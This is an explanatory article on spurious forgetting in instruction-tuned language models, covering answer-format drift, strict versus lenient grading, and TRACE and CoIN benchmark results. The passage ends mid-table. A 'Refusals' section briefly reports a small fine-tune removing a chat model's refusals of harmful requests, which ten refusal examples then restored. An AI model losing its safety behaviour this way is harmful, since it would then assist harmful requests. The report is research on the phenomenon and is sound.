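# Spurious forgetting in instruction-tuned language models

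## What is spurious forgetting?

Spurious forgetting is a drop in a language model's performance on an old task after training on something new, even though the model still has the knowledge the task needs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, after finding that a little further training could restore abilities that seemed lost. In genuine loss, the new training has erased or damaged the knowledge. The two can look the same on a test, but a model that has lost the knowledge has to learn it again, while one that has it but fails to apply it may need only a few examples.

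### Training, retraining and forgetting

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it learns is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. It learns most of its factual knowledge at this stage. But a pretrained model only continues text, so it may answer a question and then write another question. When Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they had to use a stop signal to end the output.

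Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and answers so that it does what a user asks. It is a kind of fine-tuning, which means any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning can raise a score without adding knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning, the tuned versions solved many mathematics questions that the untuned ones had got wrong. The researchers think this is probably because a tuned model can use what it already knew when someone asks plainly. Spurious forgetting is roughly the reverse effect, in which fine-tuning lowers a score without removing knowledge.

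Developers often want to add skills to a model one after another. In sequential fine-tuning, they train the model on each new task without data from the earlier ones. Retraining on all old and new data at each change would be safer but takes a great deal of computing, as Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) note in *SEFE*, a study of models that handle both images and text. Sequential fine-tuning needs less computing but risks catastrophic forgetting, which is a severe fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones, whatever the cause.

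The problem is older than language models. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen in which a small network thoroughly learned the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. When the network was then trained on the sums with 2, its accuracy on the old sums collapsed. People who learn a list of pairs and then a second list that pairs the same first items with new ones also forget the old pairs, but gradually.

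How badly a language model forgets depends on its training method. Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting in the pipelines that developers actually use, which is far less than research on continual learning had reported.

### How an answer becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a rule for comparing the model's output with them. The strictest common rule, exact match, requires the output to equal the reference. Zheng and colleagues use exact match in most of their experiments, and in some measurements they check only the first token of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, a program usually searches the output for an option letter. More lenient graders accept the right answer wherever it appears, or use a second language model to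 judge whether the reply is right in substance.

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia, lists four cities, and tells the model to answer with a letter. The model correctly answers "B", for Canberra. After further training on a task with one-word answers, it replies "Canberra" instead. Exact-match scoring gives this reply zero, so someone who saw only the score might think the model had forgotten the capital, even though the reply names the right city.

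Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming answered a question about who was president of the United States with code that often contained an answer. Other models, recently trained on programming problems, gave the number instead of the letter when a multiple-choice question's options were numbers. How much these models appeared to have forgotten depended heavily on how their answers were extracted. Lenient grading can recover the answer from many such replies, but not all. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to locate objects in pictures and then answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box. A grader can't tell from those coordinates whether the model knew the answer.

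Guessing also distorts measurements of forgetting. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, the correction used by Harmon and colleagues implies that a score of 80% on four-option questions includes nearly 7 points of lucky guesses. The model will get some of those questions wrong when it is tested again, and a naive comparison will count them as forgotten facts.

### Alignment and knowledge

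Zheng and colleagues put their idea into one line: "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". Underlying knowledge is what the weights hold. Task alignment is the model's ability to apply that knowledge to a task in the form the task demands. (The word is narrower here than in AI safety, where alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend.)

Their main experiment separates knowledge from task alignment. They pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, for instance that Curtis Chase Emley "recognizes his birth anniversary on May 28, 1952". Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about the same people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" The questions and answers contained no new facts, so the model learned to answer questions about facts it already had, which is nearly pure task alignment.

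The formula is shorthand and can't be computed, since neither term on the right has a unit. The plus sign is also misleading if taken literally. Performance requires both alignment and knowledge, so a model with perfect alignment and no knowledge would produce neatly formatted wrong answers. The paper also has a formal definition, which grew out of experiments on recovering lost performance. Still, the shorthand allows for a possibility that talk of lost knowledge leaves out, that performance can fall to zero while the knowledge remains intact. This would explain why, when the same researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark in turn, accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded with later training.

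"Knowledge" also needs a careful definition, since a model may get a fact right under one wording and wrong under another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts facts on a four-step scale that Gekhman and colleagues devised. A fact is "highly known" if the model gives it correctly under every one of several randomly assembled prompts, "unknown" if it never does, and "maybe known" or "weakly known" in between. A fact can therefore become harder to retrieve without disappearing, and any sharp boundary between stored and lost facts depends partly on how many different prompts one tries.

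### What a low score can mean

A model may fail at a task it learned earlier because it treats the prompt as a different task. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly answered "entailment" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. After it was trained to sort Yahoo questions by topic, it answered "Health and Wellness" instead, as if it had been asked for the sentences' topic.

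A model may also understand the task but answer in an unusable form, as with Canberra. A score far below chance is a good hint that one of these two things has happened. Chen and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on eight tasks in a row with ordinary fine-tuning. Afterward, its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 2.95%, much lower than it would get by picking letters at random.

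The knowledge may also be gone, in which case we would expect wrong answers in the right form. But a model can give such answers while it still stores the facts, so they are not a reliable sign of true loss, although Chen and colleagues treat them as one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies and then on new people only. Recall of some old facts collapsed and later partly returned, although those facts never reappeared in training, so they must have survived the collapse. According to the researchers, the new training had biased the model toward the new people's answers. A model in that state can name the wrong city for someone, in perfect format, while the right one is still in its weights. Accuracy at a single point in training therefore cannot show which kind of forgetting has occurred.

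### Spurious, pseudo, superficial, shallow

Researchers use several terms with slightly different meanings for this family of failures. Palit and colleagues keep the term "spurious". *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a paper on networks that sort inputs into classes, uses the related terms "shallow" and "deep". Its test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features to see what information they still carry.

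| Name | Source | What goes wrong | What it contrasts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious forgetting | Zheng and colleagues; Palit and colleagues | The model no longer applies, or can no longer reach, knowledge that it still stores | Loss of the knowledge itself |
| Pseudo forgetting | Sun and colleagues | The old instruction no longer activates an intact ability, so the model reasons its way to a wrong output | Loss of the ability |
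| Superficial forgetting | Chen and colleagues | The answer comes in the style of later tasks | "Essential" forgetting: right format, wrong content |
| Shallow forgetting | *Heads collapse, features stay* | The output is wrong, but a linear probe recovers the right class | "Deep" forgetting: the features no longer separate the classes |

"Spurious" is the broadest of these terms because it covers both misread tasks and unusable answers. "Pseudo" refers to the link between an instruction and an ability. "Superficial" refers to format, and it is the weakest claim, since Chen and colleagues say only that the knowledge may not be lost. A model can show both superficial and essential forgetting on the same task, with the bad format hiding the bad content, so they insist on repairing the format before measuring anything else.

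Two terms can cause confusion. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses "shallow alignment" to mean that task alignment reaches only the first few tokens of an answer, so a small disturbance there spoils the rest. This is a proposed explanation for spurious forgetting, not another name for it. Palit and colleagues use "catastrophic" only for lasting damage to individual facts, whereas the older usage covers any severe fall in performance.

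### Older versions of the idea

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction for human memory. Koriat (2000) gives the familiar example of failing to recall an acquaintance's name and then remembering it later. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) measured the effect in 929 high-school students. The students heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words under category headings (bomb and cannon under "weapons", for instance) and then wrote down what they remembered. Half of them had the headings on their answer sheets and half did not. When the list had 48 words, each from a different category, students with the headings recalled about 35 words and students without them recalled about 16.

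The two groups were treated identically until the test, so they must have stored about the same amount. The words that only the headings brought back were what the paper calls available but not accessible. Tulving and Pearlstone also checked whether the headings simply helped people guess. They estimated that lucky guesses could explain less than a tenth of the benefit on the list where headings gave the smallest reliable benefit.

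Work on neural networks in the 1980s used partial retraining as a reminder. Unlike a heading, this changes the network's weights. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings, then damaged that learning by training it on five new pairings. When they retrained the network on some of the old pairings, the ones they left out improved almost as much in the early stages as the ones they included, even when they included only 10 of the 100. Because the pairings were random, none held a clue to another. Their explanation is that each pairing is stored across many connections, so retraining on a few pushes all the weights back toward their earlier values. They compare this to correcting photographs from an out-of-focus camera. If you already have a sharp photograph of one of the scenes, you can compare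 it with the blurred one to work out a correction for all the others.

Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, retrained a network without any of the old material. They used a network of the same size and the same sort of random pairings. Training on five new pairings worsened performance on the original 100, and they then trained the network on five more, unrelated to either set. After one pass through this last set, performance on the original pairings had improved in 241 of 380 runs. A few passes later, fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement.

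Harvey and Stone explain their title geometrically, treating the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Forgetting moves that point away from where performance was perfect, so it now lies on a sphere centred on the old solution. In a space of many dimensions, a straight path from there toward almost any unrelated target first passes through the inside of the sphere, which briefly brings the weights closer to the old solution. By this reasoning, an hour of unicycling should help with a French exam the next day, though they warn students not to rely on it.

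Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, later described the recoveries in both lines of work as usually small and transient. But they proved that in linear networks, relearning part of the forgotten material can bring lasting improvement on the rest, and that the chance of some improvement approaches certainty as the network grows, provided the amount of material grows with it. They also proved that learning new material produces less recovery on average than relearning does. The proofs treat forgetting as random noise in the weights, whereas in a language model the disturbance comes from training on a particular new task, and the network is far from linear.

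## What do the drop and the recovery look like?

The clearest case comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran the TRACE benchmark on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built TRACE from eight tasks to measure how much chat models forget when fine-tuned on one task after another.

### The tasks and the scoring

In the first task, C-STANCE, the model reads a Chinese social media post and decides whether the writer supports, opposes or is neutral toward something. In the second, FOMC, named after the committee that sets US interest rates, it classifies a statement about monetary policy as dovish (leaning toward lower rates), hawkish (toward higher ones) or neutral. The model summarises city council meetings in the third, MeetingBank, and writes the next line of a Python program in the fourth, Py150. The fifth is ScienceQA, the multiple-choice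 science test. The sixth and seventh, NumGLUE-cm and NumGLUE-ds, are short arithmetic problems. In the last task, 20Minuten, the model simplifies German-language news articles from Switzerland.

Each task has 5,000 training examples. Zheng and colleagues trained the model on each set three to seven times before moving to the next task. After each task, they tested the model on all the tasks it had learned so far.

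*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the official scoring rules, which differ by task. C-STANCE, FOMC and the two NumGLUE tasks require an exact match. The ScienceQA grader checks only the first character, which should be the option letter. Summaries, code and simplified news get partial credit for resembling the reference.

The table below shows Zheng and colleagues' results. Each numbered column gives the scores, in percent, after the model finished the task with that number.

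| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. C-STANCE | 56.58 | 37.87 | 36.51 | 44.10 | 0.00 | 41.79 | 43.34 | 45.92 |
| 2. FOMC | | 71.25 | 29.81 | 37.06 | 0.00 | 62.41 | 66.60 | 56.42 |
| 3. MeetingBank | | | 74.07 | 69.96 | 70.17 | 65.22 | 65.03 | 70.20 |
| 4. Py150 | | | | 52.37 | 48.57 | 47.74 | 48.94 | 49.58 |
| 5. ScienceQA | | | | | 59.34 | 24.50 | 22.41 | 23.92 |
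| 6. NumGLUE-cm | | | | | | 65.34 | 21.33 | 27.15 |
| 7. NumGLUE-ds | | | | | | | 67.76 | 63.86 |
| 8. 20Minuten | | | | | | | | 42.02 |

### Two tasks that came back

Accuracy on FOMC started at 71.25% and fell to 29.81% after the model learned to summarise meetings, slightly below the one-third expected from guessing among three options. It rose to 37.06% after training on code completion, then dropped to zero after ScienceQA. The next task was arithmetic, and after it accuracy was back up to 62.41%. The arithmetic problems contain nothing about interest rates, so the model can't have relearned monetary policy from them. The rebound also went well past 37.06%, so it reversed most of the earlier loss as well as the drop from ScienceQA.

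C-STANCE followed the same path, from 44.10% to zero to 41.79%, but most of its rebound could come from the model guessing valid answers again. After a correction for lucky guesses, the 41.79% means that the model knew about 13% of the answers, compared with about 35% when it had just learned the task. FOMC's 62.41% means that it knew about 44%, compared with 57% when it had just learned that task.

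When the model scored zero on both tasks, it could still do others. Its meeting summaries scored about the same as before ScienceQA, and its code completion lost less than four points.

How much the model seems to have forgotten depends heavily on when it is tested. Researchers often measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in the old tasks' scores since the model first learned them. By this measure, the model had lost 33.9 points per task after ScienceQA, but only 14.4 after the next task and 15.7 at the end.

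### Why exactly zero?

A model that had forgotten everything about monetary policy, but still answered A, B or C at random, would score about 33% on FOMC. A model that always answered B would score the same if the three classes were equally common. On a test of 500 questions, the size Zhang and colleagues use, the chance that random letters would all be wrong is about 1 in 10^88. To score zero while giving valid letters, a model would more or less have to identify the right answers and avoid them. A zero is therefore an even stronger hint of unusable replies than a score that is merely below chance.

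The wording of the prompts is a likely reason. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints it for six of the tasks. On ScienceQA the model is told to choose an answer "and give your reasons", while on FOMC and C-STANCE it is told to give only a letter. A model just trained on ScienceQA might answer a FOMC question with the right letter followed by an explanation, which strict matching would mark wrong. The next stage, NumGLUE, has bare numbers as reference answers, so it would have trained the model to stop adding explanations. This would explain the timing of both the drop and the rebound, and why scores on tasks with partial credit hardly changed.

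This is still an inference, because Zheng and colleagues print sample replies from a different experiment, on refusals, but give only scores for TRACE. The model may have written "hawkish" where the grading required a letter, or treated the statement as a science question, and either would also produce a zero. If it did begin with a letter, we don't know how often that letter was right.

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion weights or fewer on FOMC, ScienceQA and NumGLUE-cm. They reduced every training answer to just the letter or number, and extracted the final answer from each reply before scoring it. A drop under those conditions would be much harder to attribute to added explanations.

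### Two tasks that stayed down

Accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 59.34% to 24.50% immediately after the model was trained on arithmetic, and ended at 23.92%. If Zheng and colleagues used the official first-character rule, the model could have stopped giving explanations without lowering its score, so the account that fits FOMC would not explain this drop. The model may have started answering with numbers, begun giving the same letter every time, or forgotten some of the science.

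The model may have settled on giving the same letter every time. ScienceQA also ended at exactly 23.92% in two other runs, in which Zheng and colleagues kept some of the model's layers fixed. Models that always gave the same letter would get identical scores. But the other ScienceQA scores in those runs differ from the ones above by whole percentage points, which is odd for measured accuracies, so I would not rely heavily on the exact figures in that row.

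NumGLUE-cm is the better candidate for genuine loss. The model's score on it fell from 65.34% to 21.33% after training on NumGLUE-ds. Both are sets of arithmetic problems with bare numbers as answers, so a change of answer format is unlikely to explain the drop. Zheng and colleagues count NumGLUE-cm among the tasks that behaved like FOMC, but its score recovered by less than six points. Still, the model may have been applying the method it had just learned to problems that needed the older one, which it could have retained.

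A missing rebound also doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. FOMC recovered because the next task happened to push the model in a helpful direction. Only three tasks followed ScienceQA and two followed NumGLUE-cm, so there were few chances for a similar recovery. Even after its rebound, FOMC finished nearly 15 points below its best score. Some of that gap may be real damage, and some may be further unusable replies. Separating the two requires an intervention, and Palit and colleagues point to two that have worked elsewhere: changing the prompt and training briefly on a few old examples.

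### The same dip in other models

The FOMC dip already appears in the original TRACE results from 2023. Wang and colleagues trained five chat models on the same sequence, with only one pass each through C-STANCE, FOMC and ScienceQA. The table gives each model's FOMC accuracy in percent around the ScienceQA stage. The last column gives the same models' accuracy without any TRACE training, with six worked examples in the prompt.

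| Model | Before ScienceQA | After ScienceQA | After NumGLUE-cm | Untrained, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 65.8 | 0 | 59.5 | 48.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 74.8 | 3.0 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 74.4 | 0 | 60.5 | 55.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 73.1 | 0 | 75.4 | 61.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 31.8 | 2.0 | 36.3 | 63.0 |

Four of the five models recovered to between 5 and 20 points above their accuracy with six examples in the prompt (last column). This suggests that some of what they learned from the FOMC examples survived, although prompting and training are not perfectly comparable. Without this comparison, the rebound might reflect only what a chat model already knows about hawks and doves from pretraining. The exception, Baichuan, had lost most of its FOMC accuracy before it got to ScienceQA and never regained it.

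C-STANCE also asks for a bare letter, but its score never fell to zero in these runs. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat it fell only from 45.3% to 43.5%. Perhaps the models' tendency to explain their answers carried over more easily from one English task to another than to C-STANCE, which is in Chinese. ScienceQA stayed low in the Llama-3 run, but it partly recovered in four of the five older models after the final training stage, on German news. In LLaMA-2-13B-Chat it rose from 24.1% to 55%.

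Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on versions of the tasks in which every answer included written reasoning. This time the FOMC score fell one stage earlier, from 47.6% to 0.2% after code completion, and training on ScienceQA raised it to 56.3%. They used only 500 examples per task here, so the written reasoning was not the only change. But the result fits the idea that clashing answer styles cause the zero scores, since the same science questions now raised the score instead of lowering it.

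A low score on the last task of a sequence can be misleading for the same reason. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small matrices added to the original weights. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the code completion score dropped from 57.8% to 0.4% after ScienceQA, returned to 49.5% one task later, and fell back to 0.4% after the German news task. Scores on ScienceQA and both arithmetic tasks also fell, to zero, at that last stage. The sequence ended there, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recovered. Partly because of these final scores, Wang and colleagues advised developers who care mainly about the trained tasks to prefer full fine-tuning to LoRA, but the LoRA scores may have been only temporarily low.

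Later work has reproduced the FOMC dip, though the recovery varies. *HFT* (2024), a paper on partial fine-tuning, includes a plain run on Llama 2-chat-7B for comparison. In that run, the FOMC score fell from 46.4% to 0.4% after training on ScienceQA, then rose to 43.1%. The model regained almost everything it lost during the ScienceQA training, but none of the 25 points it had lost earlier, when it learned to summarise meetings.

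Newer models can end up with nearly the opposite pattern from Zheng and colleagues' run. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used plain sequential training on TRACE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. ScienceQA finished at 86%, 86% and 73%, and FOMC at 28%, 29% and 44%. These final scores don't show whether FOMC dropped and recovered along the way. But ScienceQA was among the tasks that lost the most in one run and among those that held up best in another, so a task's content or place in the order doesn't by itself determine whether it is forgotten.

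### Rebounds on other task sequences

TRACE has one standard task order, and its largest swings in score involve strictly graded letter answers. Jiang and colleagues looked for rebounds in SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with expert-written instructions. They built several sequences of five tasks each and trained four models on them with LoRA: Llama2-7b-chat, Llama2-13b-chat, Llama3-8b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct. After each task, they also tested abilities that the sequence did not train, such as common-sense reasoning and counting the objects named in a short text.

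Jiang and colleagues often saw scores fall and then rise again during training, whereas earlier studies had mostly found that they kept falling. In one sequence, Llama2-7b-chat learned five kinds of summarising. Its score for counting objects fell from about 27 to 18 (67% of the starting value) after the second task, then rose to 33 (122%) two tasks later. The test had only 190 questions, but a swing of that size is unlikely to be noise.

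This rebound differs from the one in TRACE. The counting score never came near zero, and it ended at 146% of its starting value, so the model did more than recover an old ability. Practice at summarising may have helped it give short, direct answers. After the same sequence, Llama3-8b-chat's counting score was 73% of its starting value. Llama2-7b-chat's score on common-sense questions had fallen from 57 to 39 by the end. Further training on new tasks can restore an old score, but it doesn't do so reliably.

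### Refusals

Zheng and colleagues also report a sudden loss and return of a behaviour. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test set, but its refusal score fell to 0% after a very small fine-tune. The researchers then trained it on ten refusals that the original model had written, and the score returned to about 99%.

Ten examples seem too few to rebuild everything the model's original safety training had taught it, and Zheng and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effects of that training had survived. But the examples gave the model practice at refusing, which is what the test measures. A model that could no longer tell which requests are harmful, and had just learned to refuse everything, would also score close to 100%. The FOMC rebound is stronger evidence because it followed training on arithmetic, which gave the model no practice at judging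 statements about interest rates.

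## How does training on one answer format spoil answers in another?

The zero scores on TRACE seemed to come from replies in the wrong format, but the scores alone were not enough to confirm this. In other experiments, researchers have examined what a model writes after this kind of training.

### One reply, two scores

*CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, on eight tasks in a row. The first task, ScienceQA, asks for the letter of an option, and the last, OCR-VQA, asks for a word or phrase. After the last task, the researchers retested the model on ScienceQA. One question asked it to name the colony in a picture, with the options A. Maryland, B. New Hampshire, C. Rhode Island and D. Vermont. The prompt told the model to answer with the letter, but it replied "New Hampshire".

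The right answer was B, so the reply scores zero under exact matching. The researchers also had a second language model grade each reply from 0 to 10 on its content alone, and this one got a 10. If every reply in the test were like this, accuracy would be 0% under exact matching and 100% under the model's grading, and the whole apparent loss would come from the answer format.

Other replies from the same model are harder to interpret. Asked what was written on a building whose sign read "lion gate", it answered "Sunscreen", which scored zero under both strict and lenient grading. Asked to name the object in a picture of a pickup truck, it answered "Car", which scored zero under strict grading and 8 under lenient grading. The model evidently recognised a vehicle, but we can't tell from this answer whether it could still distinguish a pickup from a sedan. Lenient grading can therefore give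 a model credit for less exact knowledge than the test was meant to measure.

### "True" and "False" everywhere

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that built TRACE, had already seen an extreme case in a text-only model. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, they trained mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on RTE. In RTE, the model reads two sentences and answers "True" if the second follows from the first and "False" if it doesn't.

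During training, the researchers also gave the model trivia questions, each with one solved example in the prompt to show the kind of answer they wanted. After 300 training steps (a step is one update of the weights), 90% of its replies were "True" or "False". When they asked it to translate from English to German, more than 99% of its replies were "True" or "False" after 500 steps.

The researchers call this effect format specialization, meaning that the model learns the format of the new task and then uses it everywhere. They define format broadly, as whatever the training answers have in common, including their language, length, style and punctuation. After training on RTE, the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 17.6% to 0.15%, and its scores for translation and summarising fell to zero. On the two test tasks that shared RTE's format, accuracy rose from 46% to 73% on one and stayed at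 about 50%, no better than guessing, on the other.

The model learns the format first because every training example teaches it. To separate the format from the rest of the task, Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels at random, so that the sentences gave no clue to the answer and the model could learn only to say "True" or "False". They then compared the gradients, the directions in which the real and the shuffled data pushed the weights. At the start of training these were almost the same, with a cosine similarity near 1 (0 would mean they were at right angles). So the first updates on the real data taught the model little besides the format. By step 400, when nearly all the model's trivia replies were "True" or "False", the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

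This timing suggested a way to test whether learning the format causes the damage. The researchers put a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors, in front of each input. They first trained only the soft prompt. Then they froze it and trained the model's weights on the same task with the prompt still attached. If the prompt had already absorbed the format, this training would do little to encode it in the weights.

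With the soft prompt removed, the model again answered 17.6% of the trivia questions correctly, and its summaries scored slightly higher than before any RTE training. It also did about as well on RTE as the normally trained model (92.8% against 92.1%). Training the soft prompt and the weights together, rather than in sequence, still reduced trivia accuracy to below 1%.

Another possible explanation is that the second stage changed the weights very little, since the soft prompt alone reached 91.3% on RTE. A second experiment makes this less likely. After normal training on English–French translation, the model's English-to-German score with four examples in the prompt fell from 8.8 to 0.2, presumably because it was now writing French. Training with the removable prompt instead raised the score to 15.6. This training had clearly stored something about translation in the weights, and it helped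 with German once the French format was removed. Still, as the researchers acknowledge, a soft prompt is not guaranteed to absorb only the format.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found similar behaviour in Llama-2-7B. They trained it on a classification task, such as judging whether an Amazon review was positive, and then asked it to summarise articles or write questions. It mostly replied with class labels and scored close to zero. All the prompts had begun with the same symbols, so the model may have mistaken the new tasks for the one it had just learned. With differently worded prompts, the model trained on Amazon reviews still failed to write questions, but it started to summarise again, so that ability had at least partly survived the training.

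In the same study, training on writing tasks did much less harm to classification. But Yang and colleagues scored classification by taking the most probable of the allowed labels, so a model could not fail by answering in the wrong format. The difference may come from the scoring as much as from the training.

### Eight tasks with images

*CoIN* examines how much of the forgetting in a longer sequence is of this kind. The answer is a single word or phrase in six of its eight tasks, a letter in ScienceQA, and the coordinates of a box around an object in grounding. The researchers used LoRA to train LLaVA, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, which each have 7 to 9 billion weights.

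The table shows LLaVA's scores on each task just after it learned that task and at the end of the sequence. The strict scores are percentages of correct answers. The lenient scores are the second model's grades on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task, in training order | Requested answer | Strict, just learned | Strict, at the end | Lenient, just learned | Lenient, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Letter | 82.45 | 21.26 | 92 | 82 |
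| TextVQA (text in photos) | Word or phrase | 49.99 | 28.74 | 75 | 74 |
| ImageNet (naming objects) | Word or phrase | 96.05 | 10.25 | 97 | 55 |
| GQA (visual reasoning) | Word or phrase | 56.40 | 36.78 | 72 | 56 |
| VizWiz (blind people's photos) | Word or phrase | 55.45 | 32.45 | 42 | 47 |
| Grounding | Box coordinates | 31.27 | 0.83 | 58 | 52 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | Word or phrase | 62.20 | 42.50 | 75 | 58 |
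| OCR-VQA | Word or phrase | 57.08 | 57.08 | 78 | 78 |

On average, LLaVA lost 32.6 points by the strict measure and 10.9 by the lenient one. Qwen-VL lost 16.9 and 3.3. MiniGPT-v2 gained 6 points by the strict measure and stayed level by the lenient one. The researchers concluded that the models had mainly stopped following instructions and had lost much less of their knowledge. They described strict performance as the sum of reasoning capability and instruction following, a formula that closely resembles the one Zheng and colleagues published a year later.

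The ScienceQA results fit this conclusion well, with a strict loss of 61 points and a lenient loss of 10. The smaller drop in ScienceQA accuracy when there was less training on other formats also fits. Final accuracy was 54% when every task used a tenth of its data, compared with 21% when every task used all of its data.

A clash between letters and words can't explain the result on ImageNet, which had the largest loss by both measures even though it requires a word or phrase, just as the last task does. The model may have started using general words such as "car" instead of the exact names that ImageNet requires, which would be a change of style in a broader sense. Or it may have become worse at recognising objects.

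The lenient scores are also flawed, because they barely reflect learning. Before any training on the eight tasks, LLaVA had a lenient score of 83 on TextVQA. This fell to 75 when the model learned the task, while its strict score rose from 2.9% to 50%. The researchers believe LLaVA already had the necessary knowledge and learned mostly how to present it, and they may be right. But if the lenient scores miss most of the learning, they could also miss most of the forgetting.

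When GPT-4 and human AI researchers repeated the grading as a check, the average losses were 11.5 and 8.1 points, close to the original 10.9. The graders agreed less on the scores themselves. For VizWiz answers just after training, the original grader gave 42, GPT-4 gave 79 and the researchers gave 80.

### Superficial and essential forgetting

The *SEFE* paper comes from a different group, though its first author is also named Chen. It used the same eight tasks and split forgetting into the two types introduced earlier, superficial (wrong format) and essential (right format, wrong content).

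Besides letters replaced by words or box coordinates, its examples of superficial forgetting include a model that answered a grounding question with a word instead of coordinates after training on VQAv2. After training on ImageNet, the model answered "Cucumber", an ImageNet category, to a ScienceQA question that required a letter.

Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, a later version of the model, either by changing all its weights or with LoRA. The table shows the final scores for both methods. Qwen1.5-32B did the lenient grading, as it had for *CoIN*.

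| Task | All weights, strict | All weights, lenient | LoRA, strict | LoRA, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2.95 | 73.46 | 54.05 | 74.11 |
| TextVQA | 36.38 | 57.61 | 44.63 | 62.59 |
| ImageNet | 52.35 | 81.79 | 41.25 | 64.21 |
| GQA | 46.40 | 59.30 | 47.55 | 61.50 |
| VizWiz | 33.90 | 45.97 | 20.80 | 38.14 |
| Grounding | 0.00 | 77.75 | 0.85 | 43.32 |
| VQAv2 | 61.65 | 71.84 | 59.30 | 69.64 |
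| OCR-VQA | 50.00 | 70.64 | 64.30 | 80.47 |

On ScienceQA, full fine-tuning and LoRA differ by 51 points under strict grading but by less than one point under lenient grading. The strict score makes it look as if full fine-tuning nearly erased the model's knowledge of science, although by the lenient score it did no more harm than LoRA. When Chen and colleagues recast a fifth of the training examples in other answer formats, full fine-tuning ended with a strict score of 74.5% on ScienceQA, which supports the lenient score.

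Lenient grading can fail badly on grounding. The fully fine-tuned model got no boxes right but still received a lenient score of 78, its second-highest on any task. With the recast training data, it again got no boxes right, but its lenient score was 9. The grader works only with text, and Chen and colleagues found that it often gives "Yes" a high score even when that answer has nothing to do with the question. *CoIN* cites grounding, where the lenient score fell only from 58 to 52, as a sign that knowledge had survived, but a score from this grader is weak evidence of that.

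### Wrong answers in the right format

The division between superficial and essential forgetting assumes that a wrong answer in the right format shows a loss of knowledge. One of the *SEFE* examples fits this assumption poorly. After training on ImageNet, a model answered a TextVQA question with "Maillot", an ImageNet category, when the answer was a number. TextVQA asks for a single word or phrase, so "Maillot" is in the right format, and the definition taken literally would make this essential forgetting. Chen and colleagues reasonably call it superficial, because the model was plainly still answering in the style of ImageNet.

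They could see this only because "Maillot" is so out of place. If the model had just learned to name vehicles and then called a pickup a "car", the same kind of bias could be the cause, but the reply would look like an ordinary mistake, as it did with Palit and colleagues' invented biographies.

### A model that learned to count

If a new task makes certain words more likely everywhere, we should be able to measure the change directly, without grading any answers. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, October 2025, later revised) measures this change for numbers.

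The researchers trained three open image-and-text models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on five tasks in a row. The models first learned to identify bird species by choosing a letter from a list of 32 options, and then to count objects and answer with a number. Next came medical questions, answered with yes, no or a medical phrase. The last two tasks were reading text in photos and telling the time from pictures of clocks. After each task, the researchers also tested the models on eight general benchmarks not used in training. The table shows the results, in percent, for runs that changed all the weights.

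| Model and test | Start | Birds | Counting | Medical | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
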